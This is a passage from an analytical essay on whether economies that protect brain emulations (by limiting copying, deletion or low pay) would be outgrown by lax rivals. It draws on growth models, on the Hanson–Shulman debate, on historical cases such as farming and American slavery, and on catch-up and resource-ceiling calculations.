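A tax on copying falls between a funding rule and a cap. If a tax doubled the price of a new emulation, investors in Erdil and Besiroglu's model would still spend about 70 per cent of their money on emulations, but half of that would go to the government. If the government spent the revenue on consumption, growth would fall by about 38 per cent, and a one-month doubling time would become 1.6 months. If it bought factories and other equipment instead, growth would fall by 22 per cent and the doubling time would be 1.3 months. The loss in that case comes only from having too few workers for the machines.

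These losses are much smaller than those from a ban, which would return the economy to doubling about every 16 years. That fits Hanson's preference for taxes over bans.

Hanson thought "especially heavy upload taxes" might be unwise, more because of the security risk than the effect on growth. He observed that sharply segregated economic classes have often rebelled, and he wanted emulations to live, work and trade with everyone else. A tax that funded emulations' own welfare would presumably cause less resentment than one that paid humans to stop working, even at the same rate.

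### What an economy gains by deleting freely

Welfare spending is only one way protection could slow growth. Shulman describes working methods that depend on deleting emulations freely, and a protecting economy might have to do without these methods.

One method exploits the fact that people work much better at some times than at others. They get tired, distracted or bored, and they have to sleep. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the employer would load a new copy from that moment and delete it when the task was done. The employer could divide a longer job into stages, saving a new state after the emulation had learned what it needed to know. Shulman suggests that the method might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so.

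Shulman likens this gain to a "one-time flat multiplier of output", but in an economy that can build workers, it raises the growth rate as well as the level of output. Greater output buys more computers, which run more emulations, and these also work at the higher productivity. Suppose peak-state copying makes the average emulation three times as productive. If workers have a weight of 70 per cent in production, output from the same capital rises about 2.2-fold, and so does the growth rate. An economy that had doubled every month would now double every two weeks. If only half the work came in short enough pieces, growth would still rise by nearly half, and the economy would double every three weeks.

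The effect on growth lasts as long as the economy can reinvest its output in new workers at constant returns. Under a hard cap, the multiplier would raise output once, and long-run growth would depend on how fast the cap rose. The same would happen after land or energy ran out.

On these assumptions, a ban on deletion could slow growth more than guaranteeing emulations a generous standard of living. Forgoing a 2.2-fold increase in growth has the same effect as a welfare share of 54 per cent under the simple rule. A protecting economy could recover much of the lost growth by storing its used copies. Suppose that each copy works for one hour before going into storage, and that storing a copy costs a ten-thousandth as much as running one. In an economy that doubles every month, there would be about 1,050 stored copies for every running one, and the archive would add roughly 11 per cent to running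 costs. That percentage stays steady only because the economy keeps growing. If growth stopped, the archive would cost more than the working population after little more than a year.

Shulman thinks the larger benefits could come from experiments on training. An experimenter could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them, copy the best for the next round, and delete the rest. The experimenter could also alter the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of these alterations would probably leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might improve it. Shulman considers being able to delete the failures essential, since they would otherwise occupy the computers needed for the next trial.

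These gains accumulate because each round starts from the best result of the last. If they added 1 per cent a month to output per unit of capital, the growth rate would be about 13 per cent higher after a year. How far a protecting economy would fall behind depends on whether other emulations could use the results. Shulman expects some methods to work only for the individual they were developed on, and others to work for unrelated minds too. A protecting economy might learn the transferable methods from its rival without repeating the experiments, which would raise the question of whether it is right to benefit from them.

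### Whether contracts would do instead

Hanson's reply to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, accepts most of the productivity gains but doubts that they require self-sacrificing families of copies. Shulman supposes that an ordinary, self-interested emulation would rather escape than be deleted. Hanson replies that property rights, contracts and trade already solve this kind of problem cheaply. Farmers long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough, yet they accepted those terms without being devoted to a larger organism. Emulations have a further advantage, because a person can agree to the conditions of a copy's life before making the copy. The agreement might give the copy certain resources at the start and end its life when it can no longer pay for hardware.

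Hanson also argues that relying on one template has drawbacks. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. A firm that keeps returning to one saved state loses much of this learning. The copy that is best on average may also be much worse at each task than a specialist. Evolution has already shaped human minds to work in loyal teams, so selecting copies for further loyalty might reduce their mental agility. Hanson concedes, however, that the workers in some range of tasks may all be copies of one intensively trained emulation.

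This is a good reply to the claim that superorganisms would take over, and it probably also lowers the estimate of what they would add to growth. But many protections would forbid a contract that ends a copy's life when its money runs out. If ordinary contracts capture most of the gains, a lax economy can get them without finding unusually self-sacrificing people to copy, which makes its advantage easier to achieve. The reply helps a protecting economy only if its laws permit some version of the contract, perhaps one in which the copy goes into storage or retires at a slow running speed.

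Protection looks better when we consider the loss of innovation. Long-lived emulations that keep what they learn could become specialists in thousands of different trades. A lax economy could also keep such specialists, and its employers would have a reason to do so wherever they were more profitable. The value of these specialists therefore limits how much free deletion can add to growth, but it doesn't show that an economy would gain by forbidding deletion.

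### Copying too much

Unrestricted copying might also waste resources. In his 1994 article, Hanson predicts that emulations who "go wild in copying" simply because they like having many copies of themselves will become more numerous at first but fall behind in both wealth and population in the long run. Selection favours whoever earns the best long-term return on all investments, including skills and leisure as well as new copies.

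In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth is fastest when 70 per cent of investment goes into workers and 30 per cent into everything they work with. If enthusiasts over-copied and pushed the workers' share to 90 per cent, growth would fall by about 14 per cent, and a one-month doubling time would become about 1.17 months. Under the simple rule, a protecting economy with the 70/30 split and a welfare share of 14 per cent would grow as fast as the over-copying one.

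A limit on copying would therefore not slow growth if it prevented only excess copying. But an economy without limits would probably curb the excess on its own, because copies that cannot find profitable work cannot repay their loans, and after some losses lenders would stop financing them. Over-copying is likely to slow growth in the early months of a boom, when nobody, including regulators, yet knows how many workers each trade can absorb.

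### Whether contented emulations would work better

A protecting economy might recover some of its welfare spending if better-treated emulations did better work. Under the simple rule, a welfare share of 10 per cent breaks even only if it makes the economy 11 per cent more productive, and a share of 50 per cent only if it doubles productivity. Small improvements in living standards could plausibly pay for themselves, but large ones almost certainly could not.

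Even the small improvements would not give the protecting economy an advantage if employers in the lax economy made them too. Hanson argued that competing employers would keep any comfort that earns back its cost. Below some standard of living, emulations would work so badly that their output would not cover the cost of even that standard, so employers have no reason to push them below it. Comforts that pay for themselves are not part of the welfare share anyway, because they do not reduce what the economy can reinvest.

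Evidence about human workers may also be a poor guide here. A firm that exhausts its human employees has to live with the consequences or hire new ones. With peak-state copying, an employer can delete a tired or miserable emulation and load a fresh one, so it loses very little from burnout. Contentment should matter more in long projects, where restoring an earlier state would erase months of learning. In those projects, even employers that aren't required to treat emulations well have a reason to do so.

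Protection is more likely to raise output where employers do not suffer all the harm caused by their bad treatment of emulations. Hanson expects the threat of piracy to make emulations somewhat paranoid. Some might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct, and without strong encryption they might give up the great convenience of travelling as data. A government that reliably prevented piracy would save its emulations these expenses. A lax economy could also punish pirates, though, since its laws need only permit copying by people who own the original or have its consent. Similarly, one employer's cruelty may provoke a revolt that harms everyone. If a lax economy had to spend 10 per cent of its output on guards and locks, it would lose as much growth as a protecting economy that spent 10 per cent on welfare. We would have to look to the history of slavery to learn how often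 harsh economies have had such costs.

### Replacing emulations with software that feels nothing

A protecting economy could avoid most of these costs if it did not need emulations as workers. Bostrom remarks that agents without conscious lives can be highly useful to conscious beings, much as other species are useful to humans. His example is non-sentient robots that own property. Non-sentient software would need no welfare spending, and a government could allow unrestricted copying of it while limiting the copying of emulations.

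Restrepo's model divides work into *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, which need not. He suggests that producing energy, advancing science and running deliveries are bottlenecks, while the arts, hospitality and the work of judges may be supplementary. Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, output grows as fast as computing power, even if people keep some of the supplementary work to themselves. If other software could do all the bottleneck work, a protecting economy could leave supplementary work to a capped population of emulations without holding back growth.

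Software would have to replace emulations in nearly every task, though, to free growth from the cap. Suppose software could do 90 per cent of tasks at almost no cost, but a capped population of emulations had to do the rest. Under a moderate assumption about how strongly the tasks depend on one another, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could rise 100-fold. This one-time increase might keep a protecting economy ahead for a time, but the cap would then limit growth again because the remaining tasks would still require emulations.

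Software also has to be as cheap as emulations. If it needed twice as much hardware to do the same work, a protecting economy that relied on it would grow about 38 per cent more slowly than a rival that used emulations, by the same calculation as for a tax that doubles the price of a copy. In his 1994 scenario, Hanson assumes that people learn to copy brains before they learn to design minds, and he expects the age of emulations to end when artificial intelligence becomes competitive on hardware costs. Whether protection slows growth may therefore depend on which technology matures first. If software is already cheaper than emulations when the first emulation is made, an economy that allows unrestricted copying gains little from it.

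A government would still have to know that the software felt nothing. Bostrom's own example of efficient, unconscious labour is recombined modules from emulated minds, and it is unclear when such an assembly would begin to have experiences. Treating conscious software as unconscious would recreate the mistreatment that the protections were supposed to prevent, while protecting unconscious software would add welfare costs without benefiting it.

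If the software does work but feels nothing, the welfare share can fall as the economy grows. In the earlier example, the guaranteed income of one million emulations took 2 per cent of output. If their number stayed fixed while software produced all the growth, the guarantee would take about 0.06 per cent of output after five doublings, and the protecting economy would double almost as fast as its rival.

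## What does history say about harsh economies outgrowing milder ones?

No lax economy has yet competed with a protecting one, but societies that accepted worse lives for more output have competed with milder ones. The spread of farming is the best precedent for the argument that lax economies win, while the best precedent against it is the American South, where the slave states fell behind their free neighbours in population and industry. How much we can learn about emulations from either case depends on why the harsher society won or lost.

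### Farmers and foragers

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses farming as an example of a change that competition produced and almost nobody would have chosen. Farming produces more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Over thousands of years the foragers moved away, died out or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody had decided on it.

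Farming turned land into more people with a lower standard of living, much as copying would turn hardware into more workers on lower pay. Farmers who began with an economy 1 per cent as large as the foragers' would have caught up in about 6,700 years, given Hanson's estimates of how long each economy took to double.

Skeletal evidence supports most of the claim about health. Children who are hungry or often ill tend to become shorter adults, so archaeologists treat height as a rough measure of hardship. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses of populations from several continents. Early farmers ran a greater risk of famine, ate a narrower range of nutrients and caught more infections in their permanent settlements, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in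 *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adult skeletons from central and southeast Europe. They found impaired growth after farming arrived, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

In some regions, however, height stayed the same or increased. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a "mosaic" in which foragers and farmers often differed less in diet and disease than older accounts suggest. Genes also affect height. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* estimated height from ancient DNA alone and found that this estimate also fell sharply as farming reached Europe. Some of the decline in the height of European skeletons therefore probably reflects the arrival of genetically shorter people rather than hunger.

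That finding weakens the evidence that farmers lived badly but strengthens the evidence that they replaced the foragers. Most of Europe's first farmers descended from migrants from Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, although they later mixed with local foragers. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi concedes that we have no memoirs in which early farmers explain what they would have preferred. He considers displacement plausible as a broad account but not proven.

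Foragers who refused to farm were refusing the new technology itself, so farming is a better precedent for a country that banned emulation than for one that protected its emulations. A closer precedent for protection would be two farming peoples, one of which limited births to stay well fed. Assadi also points out that nobody in the Stone Age could coordinate across continents, which limits what we can learn about later societies from their failure to choose.

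### The slave and free states

America's free and slave states had much the same technology and, until 1861, the same federal government. The northern states began to abolish slavery during the War of Independence. In 1790 the states south of the Mason-Dixon line, the border between Pennsylvania and Maryland, had half the country's population. By 1860 the slave states had 38 per cent, according to slides by Bleakley and Rhode (2025), *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*. The free region's population therefore grew about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than the slave region's over those 70 years.

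The South also lost its lead in income. In 1774 it had about twice New England's income per head, even counting enslaved people in the population, according to the economics site VoxEU. Over the next seven decades, income per head grew by 1.24 per cent a year in New England and fell in the South. By 1840 the South Atlantic states were well behind the Northeast.

The table compares the regions at the time of the Civil War, using totals from the National Park Service's *Civil War Facts*. The border states, such as Kentucky and Maryland, allowed slavery but did not join the Confederacy.

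| | Free states | Border states | Confederacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 18.5 million | 3 million | 9 million |
| Enslaved people | almost none | 0.5 million | 3.5 million |
| Factories | 101,000 | 9,000 | 21,000 |
| Factory workers per 1,000 people | 59 | 23 | 12 |
| Railway miles per 10,000 people | 10.8 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Bank deposits and coin per person | $12.60 | $9.70 | $8.20 |

According to Arrington's *Industry and Economy during the Civil War*, the North produced 90 per cent of manufacturing output and made 32 times as many firearms as the South. Seven eighths of foreign immigrants settled in free states. The free states also had more railway track in total, but the Confederacy had nearly as many miles per person.

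Still, the South's wealth and income per head compared well with those of the most developed economies of the time, according to Historical Statistics of the United States, and its economy grew about as fast as the rest of the country's in the last few decades before the war. The harsher economy lost ground over the whole period, but slowly and unevenly.

### How productive slavery was

Slavery made money for slaveholders. Roger Ransom, an economic historian, reports that the value of all enslaved people in the United States rose from about $300 million in 1805 to nearly $3 billion in 1860. In the states that formed the Confederacy, about a quarter of white people's income came from the earnings of slaves. But private profit is a poor guide to total output. An Econlib essay gives the examples of piracy and monopoly, which can enrich the people who practise them without any net benefit to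 the economy.

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued that plantations were efficient as well as profitable. According to *Economics of slavery in the United States*, they estimated that plantations that worked slaves in closely supervised gangs got 35 per cent more from their inputs than free Northern farms. They also found that plantations put about two thirds of their people to work, compared with one third of the free population, according to a summary from San José State University. Planters did this by finding tasks for children and the elderly and by running nurseries so that mothers could return to the fields.

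Critics attacked Fogel and Engerman's measure of plantation efficiency. A review in The New York Review of Books objected that it did not count output in physical units such as bales or bushels. If the measure values crops by their price, strong demand for cotton makes plantations look more efficient even when nobody is working any better. The debate left their boldest claims looking weaker, but few economic historians returned to the older view that slavery had been dying out because it was unprofitable.

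Bleakley and Rhode (2024), in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, used land values to test whether slavery made places more productive. Workers and capital can move but land can't, so if slavery raised a place's productivity, its land should have been worth more. They compared counties on either side of the 1860 border between free and slave states, where soil and climate are similar. The slave side had about 6 more non-white people per thousand acres but 40 fewer white people, so it was about half as densely populated. Its farmland was worth about 55 per cent less per acre. When they repeated the comparison at other state borders, where slavery's legal status did not change, the differences mostly disappeared.

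Their explanation is that free workers disliked living in a slave society. In a 2025 Hoover Institution seminar, *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, Bleakley said that wages were about 10 per cent higher on the slave side and that most settlers went to the free side anyway. White men in slave states could be made to serve on slave patrols, and a revolt might kill them whether or not they owned slaves. Free states also had more public schools. Wages that are 10 per cent higher could take at least half the value of the land. If labour is half of a farm's costs, total costs rise by 5 per cent. The landowner has to absorb the increase, because capital will leave if it earns less than elsewhere, and land receives only 5 to 10 per cent of output.

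Francis (2025), in *Did Slavery Impede the Growth of American Capitalism?*, disputes their statistical methods and conclusion. After abolition, farm values in the former slave states fell relative to the national average, and they fell furthest and stayed low longest where the most people had been enslaved. If slavery had held land values down, abolition should have raised them. Francis concludes that slavery promoted growth by supplying cheap labour in places where free Americans preferred not to settle.

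This is a serious objection, but falling land values are weaker evidence than Francis suggests. Land prices can fall when landowners lose cheap labour, even if total output stays the same, because those prices don't include the freed workers' gains. The war had also wrecked much of the region. The population gap at the border does not depend on land prices, and it suggests that slavery drove away more workers than it supplied, at least there. Francis may well be right about the malarial cotton districts further south.

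*The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) uses a model of the whole 1860 economy to estimate what emancipation would have done without a war. In the model, total output rises by 9.1 per cent. Farming shrinks by 5.4 per cent while manufacturing grows by more than a quarter, as freed workers leave the fields and move north. Slaveholders had kept many of them in remote districts, partly because escape was harder there. The model assumes the economy would have been efficient without slavery, which favours this result.

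The 9.1 per cent is a level effect. The free region's faster population growth would have opened a gap of that size in about 12 years, so most of the divergence must have had other causes. *Slavery and the Rise of the Nineteenth-Century American Economy* (Wright, 2022) blames the South's failure to welcome immigrants, build transport and educate most of its people. Wright's shorter article in Behavioral Scientist, *Slavery and Economic Growth in the Early United States*, explains that planters had little interest in these things because their wealth was in people they could move or sell elsewhere, so it did not depend on local roads or towns. They also had no need to attract workers. The railway figures suggest that the South had partly caught up in transport by 1860, but it had not done so in schooling or industry.

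Slaveholders also had political reasons to resist development. Bleakley paraphrases a governor of South Carolina who welcomed a little manufacturing as long as it never became powerful enough to compete with the planters. In Congress, Southern members opposed free land for small farmers and a railway to the Pacific. Both measures passed in 1862, after most Southern members had left Congress. Slaveholders thus held back the economy of the free states as well as their own for as long as the two shared a government.

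### Forced labour in other countries

Studies from outside the United States mostly point the same way, although many measure something different. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell examined a Spanish system that, from 1573 to 1812, required villages inside a fixed boundary to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver and mercury mines. She found that households just inside the old boundary consume about 25 per cent less today than households just outside it.

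Nathan Nunn's *Slavery, Inequality, and Economic Development in the Americas* (2008) found that countries where slaves made up a larger share of the population in 1750 tend to be poorer now. This is only a correlation among a few dozen economies. Slavery was also concentrated in places suited to sugar, and those places may have had other disadvantages.

Both studies measure income generations after the coercion ended, so they don't show whether it raised output while it lasted. A lax economy might overwhelm its rival during two years of fast growth, even if it then stagnated for two centuries. The land outside Dell's boundary also had large estates with harsh practices of their own, so the comparison is not simply between forced and free labour. Evidence from Russia is more direct. Allen and colleagues cite work by Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, who found that productivity in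 both farming and manufacturing rose in the areas that the abolition of serfdom affected most.

### Growth from more inputs and growth from better techniques

Harsh economies have sometimes grown very fast by putting more people and equipment to work. Economists separate this kind of growth from the effect of better techniques by writing output as

Y = T × K^0.3 × L^0.7

where K is capital, L is the number of workers and T is how much the economy gets from a given amount of both. The weights here are the same 30 and 70 per cent as in Erdil and Besiroglu's model. Raising T can continue for as long as people have new ideas, but a country soon runs out of idle people to put to work.

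The Soviet Union is the usual example. Its industry grew so quickly in the mid-twentieth century that many Western observers expected it to overtake the United States. The economist Paul Krugman argued in *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994) that this growth had come almost entirely from extra inputs, as the state moved peasants into factories and held down consumption to pay for investment. He thought Singapore's growth was similar, although Singapore was far less brutal. Between 1966 and 1990 the employed share of its population rose from 27 to 51 per cent and investment rose from 11 per cent of output to more than 40, increases that could not be repeated.

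Fogel and Engerman's plantations had the same limitation. If one society puts two thirds of its people to work and another one third, the first has twice the workers and, by the formula, produces about 62 per cent more from the same population and capital, but it gets that increase only once. If techniques in the milder society improve one percentage point a year faster, it will catch up in about 49 years.

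An economy that allows unrestricted copying can build its workers, so it can grow just by adding inputs until it reaches its resource limit. This is the most important difference between emulations and every harsh economy of the past. The Soviet Union, for example, could not grow this way because it had no way to manufacture trained engineers.

### What carries over to emulations

Between 1805 and 1860, the average price of an enslaved person in the United States rose from about $300 to about $750. Legal imports had ended in 1808, and the enslaved population took nearly 30 years to double. A planter who wanted to reinvest his profits in more workers mostly had to outbid other planters for people who already existed, which raised prices without adding labour. The owner of a profitable emulation could spend the same money on hardware and have another worker at once.

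Most of the disadvantages that economists have found in slavery also depend on facts about human workers. Enslaved people ran away and had good reason to withhold effort, but an owner could keep an emulation on a sealed computer, or avoid coercion by selecting willing people to copy. Free workers avoided the slave states, and landowners there had to pay more to attract them. A lax economy would need only a few willing migrants, because it could copy them to create its entire workforce. Neglecting schools, as the South did, would matter less too, since an employer could train one emulation and copy the result.

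Bleakley doubts that skilled work needs freedom, pointing out that Soviet prison camps got prisoners to do research on bombers. The South's weakness in manufacturing is sometimes taken as evidence that skilled work does need freedom. The Soviet example shows that skilled people can be coerced, but not that coercing them is efficient.

The political lesson carries over better. People who own a large stock of one kind of worker have a reason to oppose whatever would make those workers less valuable. Firms that had invested heavily in emulations might, for example, lobby against software that did the same work more cheaply. They would have a stronger interest in local development than planters did, because data centres and power stations are harder to move than enslaved people were. But an economy that allows unrestricted copying is not guaranteed good government, and its richest owners could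 still write its other rules.

So the American case is good evidence against a general law that harsher economies grow faster. It is much weaker evidence that a lax emulation economy would grow slowly, because several of the mechanisms that held the South back would be weak or absent there.

### Why modern experience may mislead

Many countries keep policies that seem to reduce their output. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many governments restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. Relaxing the rules could give these countries more energy without the medical costs and lost working days that pollution causes. Constitutions and religious practices have also lasted for centuries without an obvious competitive advantage. If these policies and practices can last, protections for emulations might too.

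Assadi gives two reasons not to rely on this. One is that most people now live far above subsistence, which gives societies room to make expensive choices. In the interview he contrasts a subsistence fisherman, whose survival depends on being right about where the fish are, with a modern person, whose survival hardly depends on their political opinions. If economic growth eventually slows and population keeps rising, as it could with copying, that room will disappear.

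His other reason is that technology has been changing too quickly for selection to spread the institutions that suit each kind of economy. A new kind of economy can make an institution obsolete before it has spread. If techniques stopped improving, even an institution with a small advantage would have time to spread.

This second reason doesn't fit the race between emulation economies well. It implies that competition will be strongest after technology has matured, but the argument that lax economies would grow faster depends on a boom, a time of rapid change. A boom could still be decisive if output doubled many times between major changes in technology. But if each new technique changed which laws were best for growth, the lead might pass back and forth between the two economies.

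Another, simpler explanation for why policies that reduce growth survive is that economies grow slowly anyway. If a policy cuts a country's growth rate by a twentieth, from 2 per cent a year to 1.9, the country will be about 9 per cent smaller after a century than it would have been, and hardly anyone will notice. In an economy that doubles every month, a policy that cut growth by the same proportion would leave the country less than half the size of its rival after two years, a much larger loss than restrictions on nuclear power have ever caused.

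## How long could a head start hold off a faster-growing rival?

A lax economy would probably start well behind. If most governments protected their emulations, the first lax jurisdiction might have a thousandth of world output, or about $100 billion a year. How long the others could stay ahead depends on their *head start* (R), which is how many times larger they are than the lax economy at the start. If both sides grow at steady rates and the lax economy grows faster, it eventually catches up unless it runs out of sunlight first. If larger economies grow faster, it may never catch up.

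### Catching up at steady growth rates

After t months, an economy that doubles every d_L months has doubled t/d_L times, and its rival has doubled t/d_P times. To draw level, the lax economy has to complete log₂(R) more doublings than the protecting one, where log₂(R) is the number of doublings in an R-fold increase. The catch-up time T is therefore

T = log₂(R) / (1/d_L − 1/d_P)

A thousandfold head start equals about ten doublings. If the lax economy doubles every month and the protecting economy every two months, the lax economy gains half a doubling on its rival each month and catches up in about 20 months. If the protecting economy doubles every 1.1 months, the lax economy gains only one doubling every 11 months and needs about 110 months, or just over nine years.

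Under the simple rule that ties growth to the welfare share c, the catch-up time is T = d_L × log₂(R) / c. Halving the welfare share doubles the catch-up time. Enlarging the head start has less effect, because a lead ten times as large adds only 3.3 doublings. The table assumes that the lax economy doubles every month.

| Protecting economy doubles every | Welfare share | Catch-up time, R = 2 | R = 10 | R = 1,000 | Protecting economy's growth by then, R = 1,000 |
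|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 months | 9% | 11 months | 37 months | 110 months | 10³⁰-fold |
| 1.5 months | 33% | 3 months | 10 months | 30 months | 1,000,000-fold |
| 2 months | 50% | 2 months | 7 months | 20 months | 1,000-fold |

The same formula applies whatever makes one side grow faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, warns that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster than democracies by reinvesting more or ignoring environmental rules, which could shift power "perhaps decisively".

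Monthly doubling may be much too fast. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used American data on what 398 industries buy from one another and what equipment they need to calculate how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce itself with today's manufacturing methods. It could double in about a year if it reinvested everything, and in about two years at moderate rates of saving. Binder's calculation is for AI and robots, and growth would be slower still if emulations needed more hardware. If the lax economy doubles every year, the months in the table become years. With a thousandfold lead, the protecting economy then stays ahead for 20 years in the worst case and more than a century in the best.

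Total output may overstate the protecting economy's lead, because only some industries matter in the boom. Binder finds that the American economy has too many services and consumer goods, and too little mining and heavy manufacturing, to grow at the maximum rate, and that converting it would take several years. A lax jurisdiction that built its industry from nothing could put almost everything into factories and computers. If only a tenth of the protecting economy's output came from the industries that matter, its thousandfold lead in total output would be about a hundredfold lead in those industries. That would shorten the catch-up time by only a third, from 20 months to about 13 in the example with two-month doubling.

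Starting late would be far more damaging. A lax economy that doubles every month grows a thousandfold in ten months, so a government that spent that time debating its copying laws, while its own economy grew at ordinary rates, would lose its whole lead. In a Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the world, Tom Davidson does a similar calculation for a single company. If it owned $1 trillion of equipment that doubled every month, it would pass the $400 trillion owned by everyone else within nine months. Davidson thinks equipment probably wouldn't double that fast when AI first becomes able to do all human work, but he came to think it more plausible after AI has had time to improve itself. A head start in size would therefore do little for a protecting economy unless that economy joined the boom near the beginning.

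### What happens if resources run out first

The longest catch-up times in the table could never occur. The world now uses about 20 trillion watts of energy. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 170,000 trillion watts, which is 13 doublings above present use, and the sun's whole output is 44 doublings above it. An economy would have to double 100 times to grow 10³⁰-fold, so it would reach any resource limit in the solar system long before its rival caught up.

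Suppose that the protecting economy is n doublings below the ceiling. It gets there after n × d_P months. The lax economy starts log₂(R) doublings further down, so it needs (n + log₂(R)) × d_L months. The protecting economy fills the ceiling first if

d_P / d_L < 1 + log₂(R) / n

With a thousandfold head start, the protecting economy can have a doubling time up to 1.76 times its rival's without being overtaken before growth reaches its ceiling, if that ceiling is the sunlight reaching Earth. If the ceiling is the sun's whole output, the limit is 1.23 times. The next table converts these limits into welfare shares. It measures economic size by energy use and assumes that the protecting economy starts with all of today's energy use.

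| Ceiling | Doublings available (n) | Largest welfare share, R = 2 | R = 10 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 6.4 | 13% | 34% | 61% |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | 7% | 20% | 43% |
| The sun's whole output | 44 | 2% | 7% | 18% |

A low ceiling favours the protecting economy because its rival has less time to catch up. If running costs take 40 per cent of output, as in the earlier example, the limits of 43 and 18 per cent fall to about 26 and 11 per cent of output. Emulations could then earn about 65 per cent above subsistence in a race for Earth's sunlight, but only 28 per cent in a race for the whole sun.

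A protecting economy can reach the ceiling first and still lose most of its lead. With a welfare share of one third, one that began 1,000 times larger than its rival would be only about 11 times larger by the time all the Earth's sunlight was in use. It would still have more than nine tenths of the total, and its rival could then grow only by buying energy, taking it or using it better.

These limits rest mainly on two assumptions, that both economies have the same technology and that both have the same access to resources. If the lax economy invented a cheaper solar collector and kept it secret, it would double faster than the welfare share alone implies. Access could matter even more. The calculation assumes that nobody owns the deserts or the oceans, so each resource goes to whoever builds on it first. If each economy could use only its own territory, and territory were proportional to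 initial output, a lax economy that started with a thousandth of its rival's output would run out of sunlight while it was still smaller than its rival, unless the welfare share exceeded about 76 per cent. Secure borders would therefore help the protecting economy more than a modest cut in welfare spending would.

Energy is also an imperfect measure of an economy's size. If output per watt rose a thousandfold in both economies, they would have ten more doublings before the energy ran out, and the limits of 43 and 18 per cent would fall to 30 and 16.

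Other materials would probably slow growth before sunlight did, but Binder does not expect them to stop it. Mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc might take two or three times as much equipment over the first several doublings, but in Binder's model, depletion of these metals reduces growth by only about 2 or 3 per cent of its previous rate. Oil is scarcer. Building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves, and switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth more than the depletion of metals would. The economies could also agree to stop growing well below the ceiling, but Binder argues in Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) that competition makes such restraint unstable.

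### If larger economies grow faster

When growth rates are constant, a larger economy doubles no faster than a smaller one. Davidson's main argument is that growth will become superexponential once AI can do all physical and mental work, because output can then buy the labour that produces more output and better techniques. A larger economy would then double faster than a smaller one.

Davidson represents such growth with the hyperbolic equation introduced earlier, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), in which an economy of size Y grows at the rate kY. Suppose now that the constant k is smaller for the protecting economy (k_P) than for the lax one (k_L). The protecting economy is R times larger, so it grows faster from the first day if

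R > k_L / k_P

The protecting economy's lead then widens, which increases its advantage in growth, and the lax economy never catches up. If the two economies differ only in the protecting economy's welfare share, the condition becomes R > 1/(1 − c). A twofold head start is enough for any welfare share below 50 per cent, and a thousandfold one for any share below 99.9 per cent. For example, a protecting economy that starts twice as large as its rival and has a welfare share of 25 per cent will be four times as large by the time the rival has doubled. It will be eight times as large when the rival has reached two and a half times its starting size.

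The hyperbolic equation is an extreme case, because doubling the size of an economy also doubles its growth rate. A much weaker effect would still help the larger economy. If each doubling in size raised the growth rate by only 7 per cent, an economy 1,000 times as large as its rival would grow about twice as fast for the same rate of investment, just enough to offset a welfare share of 50 per cent. A tenfold lead would offset a share of about 20 per cent. So a large head start could be permanent even if size had only a slight effect on growth, as long as each economy kept the benefits of its size to itself.

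Trade makes that condition hard to meet. Davidson points out that countries that trade extensively grow as one economic unit, so the largest trading bloc pulls ahead rather than the largest country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world.

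Davidson thinks a leader in AI could plausibly reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. If AI raised American output eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 72 per cent of the world total. A similar rise would give China two thirds. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half, so as a bloc they would not need such a rise.

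By this argument, whichever rules on emulations most of the world economy adopts have the advantage. A protecting bloc with 90 per cent of output could refuse to trade with lax jurisdictions and leave them further behind every month. If the bloc had only 40 per cent and the lax countries traded freely with each other, the bloc would be the one falling behind.

Refusing to trade would sharply reduce a country's output, because no country can make everything it needs. Davidson's example is computer chips, whose production depends on specialised steps in many countries. In Davidson's illustration, a sudden break in trade cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what was left, and if its output doubled every month, it would recover the loss in about seven weeks. Davidson considers a gradual separation more likely. The leader might also avoid the loss by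 threatening a break to negotiate terms of trade that preserve its lead. A small lax jurisdiction would have little bargaining power, since it could make fewer of the things it needed.

A bloc that outgrew the world might also set a dangerous precedent. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, that AI might make promises enforceable, and that a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. Countries that joined forces to protect emulations would share an ideology. Their greater problem might be a member that stayed in the bloc and kept its trade benefits but quietly stopped enforcing the limits on copying.

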